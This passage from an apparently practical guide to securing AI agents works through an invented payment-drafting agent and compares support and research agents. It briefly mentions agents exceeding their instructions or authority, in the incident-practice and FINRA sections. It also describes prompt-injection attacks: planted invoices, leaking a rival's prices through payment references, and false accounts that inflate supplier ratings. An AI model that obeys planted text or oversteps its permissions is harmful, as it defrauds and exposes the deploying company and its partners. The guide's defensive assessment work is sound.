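independent ones. For 30 attacks run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If no attempt succeeds, the results can't show what the correlation is, so the cautious choice is to count only the different attacks.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, so testers should adapt their attacks to the defences, as a real attacker would. The company should hold back some attacks so that it can test the repaired system on ones its engineers haven't seen.

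The rule of three is more dependable for ordinary errors, because a company can draw a random sample of past work. If an agent handles 300 randomly chosen invoices correctly, its error rate on future invoices is unlikely to exceed about 1%, as long as they resemble past ones.

### A worked assessment: drafting supplier payments

The manufacturer from the financial analysis section wants an agent to read suppliers' documents, rate each supplier's financial health and draft payments for staff to release. The company receives 1,000 invoices a month. All the figures in this example are invented.

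**Inputs.** Suppliers write the invoices and the published accounts, but anyone can email the invoice address. Journalists and anonymous posters write the news. Employees maintain the order and delivery records. The company discovers that suppliers can edit their bank details through an online portal, although it had assumed that employees maintained these too. An attacker with a supplier's password could therefore change the account number that the company planned to check invoices against. Before continuing the assessment, the company changes the portal so that an employee has to confirm each new account by calling a number already on file.

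**Data, actions and outward channels.** The agent can read contracts and agreed prices, draft payments, search the news and email questions to suppliers. Data could obviously leave through email and web searches. The team also lists the payment reference, because the recipient can read it. Nobody can explain why the agent needs to send email, so the company removes that tool.

**Worst outcomes.** The team lists what could go wrong and looks for a control outside the model.

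| What goes wrong | Worst outcome | Can the company undo it? | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice gives a thief's account number | The thief receives the full amount | Rarely, once the money has moved | Code takes the account number only from the supplier record |
| A supplier bills for goods it never delivered | The company pays for nothing | Sometimes, through a dispute | Code matches the invoice to the order and delivery |
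| A failing supplier publishes false accounts | The company places a large order and never receives the goods | No | Evidence from a bank, an auditor or a credit agency |
| Planted text requests another customer's or supplier's prices | A rival learns them | No | Limits on searches and on payment references |
| The agent misreads an amount or drafts a payment twice | The company overpays | Usually | Code compares totals and looks for duplicates |

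**Autonomy.** The agent may read documents and create drafts alone, but a person has to release every payment. The agent may never add a payee or change an account number. Reviewing about 50 drafts a day at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours. The company expects code to match four-fifths of the drafts to an order and a delivery. If those take one minute each to review and the rest take ten, the daily review would take about two hours and 20 minutes, which the company's staff can manage.

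**Identity.** The bank can create an account that can draft payments but not release them. The agent's credentials expire after each batch, its logs go to a system it can't write to, and the finance controller is responsible for the agent. If the bank had offered only full accounts, the company would have stopped at this step.

**Model.** The company tests two models on 100 different planted documents, using the reasoning settings it plans to deploy. Attacks succeed 12 times against the cheaper model and twice against the other. The two models extract figures equally well, so the company chooses the more resistant one.

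**Attacks on the whole system.** Testers who know about every check try 300 different ways to get a payment drafted to an unapproved account, and all fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. But the company has better evidence, because the code never accepts an account number from the model. Programmers can check this by inspecting every path that creates a draft, including any separate one like the faulty path at Meta.

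The testers find that an invoice can get the agent to leak a rival's agreed price by copying it into the payment reference. The company changes its code to generate the reference from the invoice number, and new attacks through the reference fail.

The supplier ratings do much worse. False but consistent accounts or news improve a supplier's rating in 35 of 100 tests. The agent has no independent source to check them against, so the company returns to step 4 and stops using the agent to rate suppliers.

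**Reliability.** The agent then processes 600 past invoices that nobody used to build it. Nine drafts are wrong. The matching code catches eight, but the ninth, a duplicate invoice with a new number, would have reached a reviewer. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 0.8%, or eight drafts a month. The company improves the duplicate check and tells reviewers to look for this error.

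The company approves the agent for drafting payments, refuses to let it rate suppliers, and attaches these conditions:

- A person releases each payment in the bank's own system, after seeing the order, the delivery record and the date of the last change to the supplier's bank details.
- For the first month, staff prepare every payment themselves and compare their work with the agent's drafts.
- For the next two months, the agent drafts payments only to long-standing suppliers and only up to $5,000. After that, the limit rises to $25,000.
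- Released payments wait until the next working day, so that staff can cancel them.
- The finance controller can cut off the agent's bank access within minutes, and tests this every month.
- Any draft to an unlisted account stops the agent until someone has found the cause.
- The approval lapses when the company changes the model, a tool or a source of documents, until it has repeated the relevant tests.

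An analyst will rate the suppliers, using the agent's summaries and a report from a credit agency.

This decision doesn't fully follow the advice of the five countries' agencies, which say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Drafting is arguably low-risk, because a draft moves no money, but the agent still reads confidential prices. A cautious company could reject the project for that reason. One that goes ahead should record why it accepts the risk and who decided.

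### What changes for support and research agents

The steps stay the same for the other two kinds of agent, but several of the answers differ.

| Part of the assessment | Support agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Treat every message, attachment and form field as potentially hostile | List types of site, since nobody can list every author, and exclude those the task doesn't need |
| Outward channels | Include the reply itself | Include search queries |
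| Worst outcomes | A stranger takes over an account, or the agent promises something the company must honour | Managers act on a false finding, or internal files leak |
| Autonomy | Take the customer's identity from the login, and send exceptions to a person | Cut off web access before the agent opens internal files |
| Attack tests | Hold long conversations in which testers adapt to each reply | Plant false claims as well as instructions, on more than one site |
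| Reliability tests | Ask about policies that don't exist, and repeat each task | Check whether sources support the claims, not only whether they exist |
| First stage | One type of request, with an easy way to reach a person | Topics that staff already know well |

A support agent also needs a permission check for every request. In an example from the five countries' agencies, an agent that sorts support tickets includes a scheduling component from another company. The organisation grants broad access when the system starts and never rechecks it. An attacker who takes over the component can then use account functions and later reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. A login check at the start of the conversation wouldn't prevent this.

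A research agent's citations are easy to sample. If a person checks 60 randomly chosen citations and all of them support their claims, the error rate could still be as high as about 5% by the rule of three. Someone also has to look for independent evidence for any claim that would change an important decision.

### Who is responsible for what

Several companies usually supply the parts of an agent, and each controls only some of the defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides the work among five parties in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The table applies this division to the payment agent.

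| Party | What it can do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injection, and assess the risks of likely uses | The maker of the model |
| Tool provider | Secure the tool and its updates | The maker of the invoice reader |
| Deployer | Limit access, isolate the agent, check inputs and outputs, monitor and keep logs | The manufacturer |
| Third party | Check an agent's authority when it uses their service | The bank |
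| User | Choose the task, and grant or withdraw permissions | The accounts clerk |

The model's developer can't know which suppliers the manufacturer has approved, so it makes sense for the manufacturer, as the deployer, to set the limits on payments, even though it can't retrain the model. The Forum adds that standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, protect a company only if people implement them carefully. Some developers keep directories of vetted tools, and a company can test any other tool in an isolated environment before giving it real data.

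The Forum's division of responsibilities assigns a lot of work to the deployer, which suits its members. It works less well when a vendor runs the whole agent on its own servers, as OpenAI did in the ShadowLeak case. A vendor that controls the agent's outbound connections should be responsible for restricting them.

Contracts and the law determine who pays for a loss, and the customer may claim from the company they dealt with, as Air Canada's passenger did. Before launch, the manufacturer should agree on liability with its software suppliers and name someone inside the company who is accountable for the agent.

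### Questions for a vendor

A buyer learns more from specific questions than from asking whether a product is secure:

- Which model and reasoning setting did you test, and will you warn us before you change either?
- Who wrote the attacks, did they know how your defences work, and how many attempts could they make?
- Which attacks succeeded, and what did you change afterwards?
- Which limits do you enforce in code, and which depend on instructions to the model?
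- Can we give the agent narrower rights than the employee who uses it, and how quickly can we revoke them?
- Which outside addresses can the agent contact, including from your servers?
- Do the logs show every tool call and the text that preceded it, and can the agent change them?
- Who else receives our data, and how long do they keep it?
- How soon will you tell us about a flaw, and which losses will you cover?

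A vendor that reports no successful attacks may have a strong product or may have tested it with weak attacks. The answer to the second question helps a buyer tell the difference. If the vendor refuses to share its results, the buyer can ask to run its own tests. If the vendor refuses that too, the buyer can't complete steps 6 and 7 and should limit the agent to tasks where a hijacking would do little harm.

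Many buyers are probably not ready to ask these questions. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports Cisco's finding that most organisations planned to deploy agents, while 29% said they were prepared to secure them. Cisco sells security products, and the article doesn't say who paid for the survey. The 29% figure also measures organisations' confidence, which may have little to do with their actual security.

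### Voluntary guidance

Most security guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires a company to follow it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the guidance by agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on 1 May 2026. The agencies recommend restricting agents to low-risk tasks, increasing their independence in stages and reducing it again after failures. They want a person to approve actions that have a large effect or are hard to reverse. They admit that current evaluation methods miss important problems and may give different results after small changes in wording, so a good test result shouldn't replace these limits on agents.

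The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open community of security specialists, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, which includes hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. A company can use the list after step 3 to look for threats it has missed. Because the list only names risks, "OWASP compliant" isn't a test result, and a vendor who claims it should explain what it checked.

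NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation led the work. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Companies looking for NIST's guidance may need to search for both terms.

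NIST also plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated on 20 October 2026, listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. The identity principles that Booth and colleagues published a week later are more immediately useful, though NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully satisfy all of them.

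On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses, a fast way to stop the agent, drills and a record of near-misses. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also call for a structured risk assessment before deployment and for leaders to be satisfied with that assessment before work starts.

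A deployer should adapt the agencies' definition of an incident before using it. The definition covers significant "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed because an attacker directed it. If the payment agent sent money to a thief after reading a planted invoice, the injection wouldn't qualify as the primary cause of this type of incident. The theft would still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so the manufacturer's response plan has to cover both types.

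Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed. One of the ten practices tells operators to coordinate with affected parties, but that helps only if the operator notices the incident and contacts them. A company that other people's agents might attack needs its own monitoring.

### Law and financial regulation

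Laws that predate AI agents already apply to much of what they do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to protect personal data with security suited to the risk. If a prompt injection leaks customers' records, the company must generally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the company's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, it must assess the impact beforehand. It also needs a suitable contract with any vendor that processes the data for it.

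The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, the restriction still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture. A bank that relies on an employee to approve an agent's refusals therefore has both a legal and a security reason to prevent approval fatigue.

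The EU's AI Act, a separate law, takes effect in stages. Since August 2026, it has required providers of systems that talk to people to make clear to them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds its own support agent may count as a provider, and shouldn't let the agent sign emails with a human name without explanation. The Act classes systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. That category wouldn't cover an agent that only checks companies' invoices. Deployers of high-risk systems will have duties that include human oversight and keeping logs, but these have not yet taken effect.

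Financial firms have further duties, which wouldn't apply to the manufacturer:

- **United States, brokers.** FINRA, which oversees brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its existing rules also apply when they use generative AI. The reminder is guidance, but the rules behind it, including the duty to supervise a firm's activities, are binding on members. In December 2025 it warned about agents that act without human approval or beyond their authority.
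- **United States, banks.** Guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011 advised banks to have people independent of a model's developers check it. Regulators revise such guidance, so a bank should confirm which version applies to it and whether that version covers agents.
- **United Kingdom.** The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan separate rules for AI. Its Consumer Duty, a binding rule since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including when software deals with them.
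- **Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, and included agents in them. Its guidelines aren't law, but it can take a firm's failure to follow them into account when it judges how risky the firm is.
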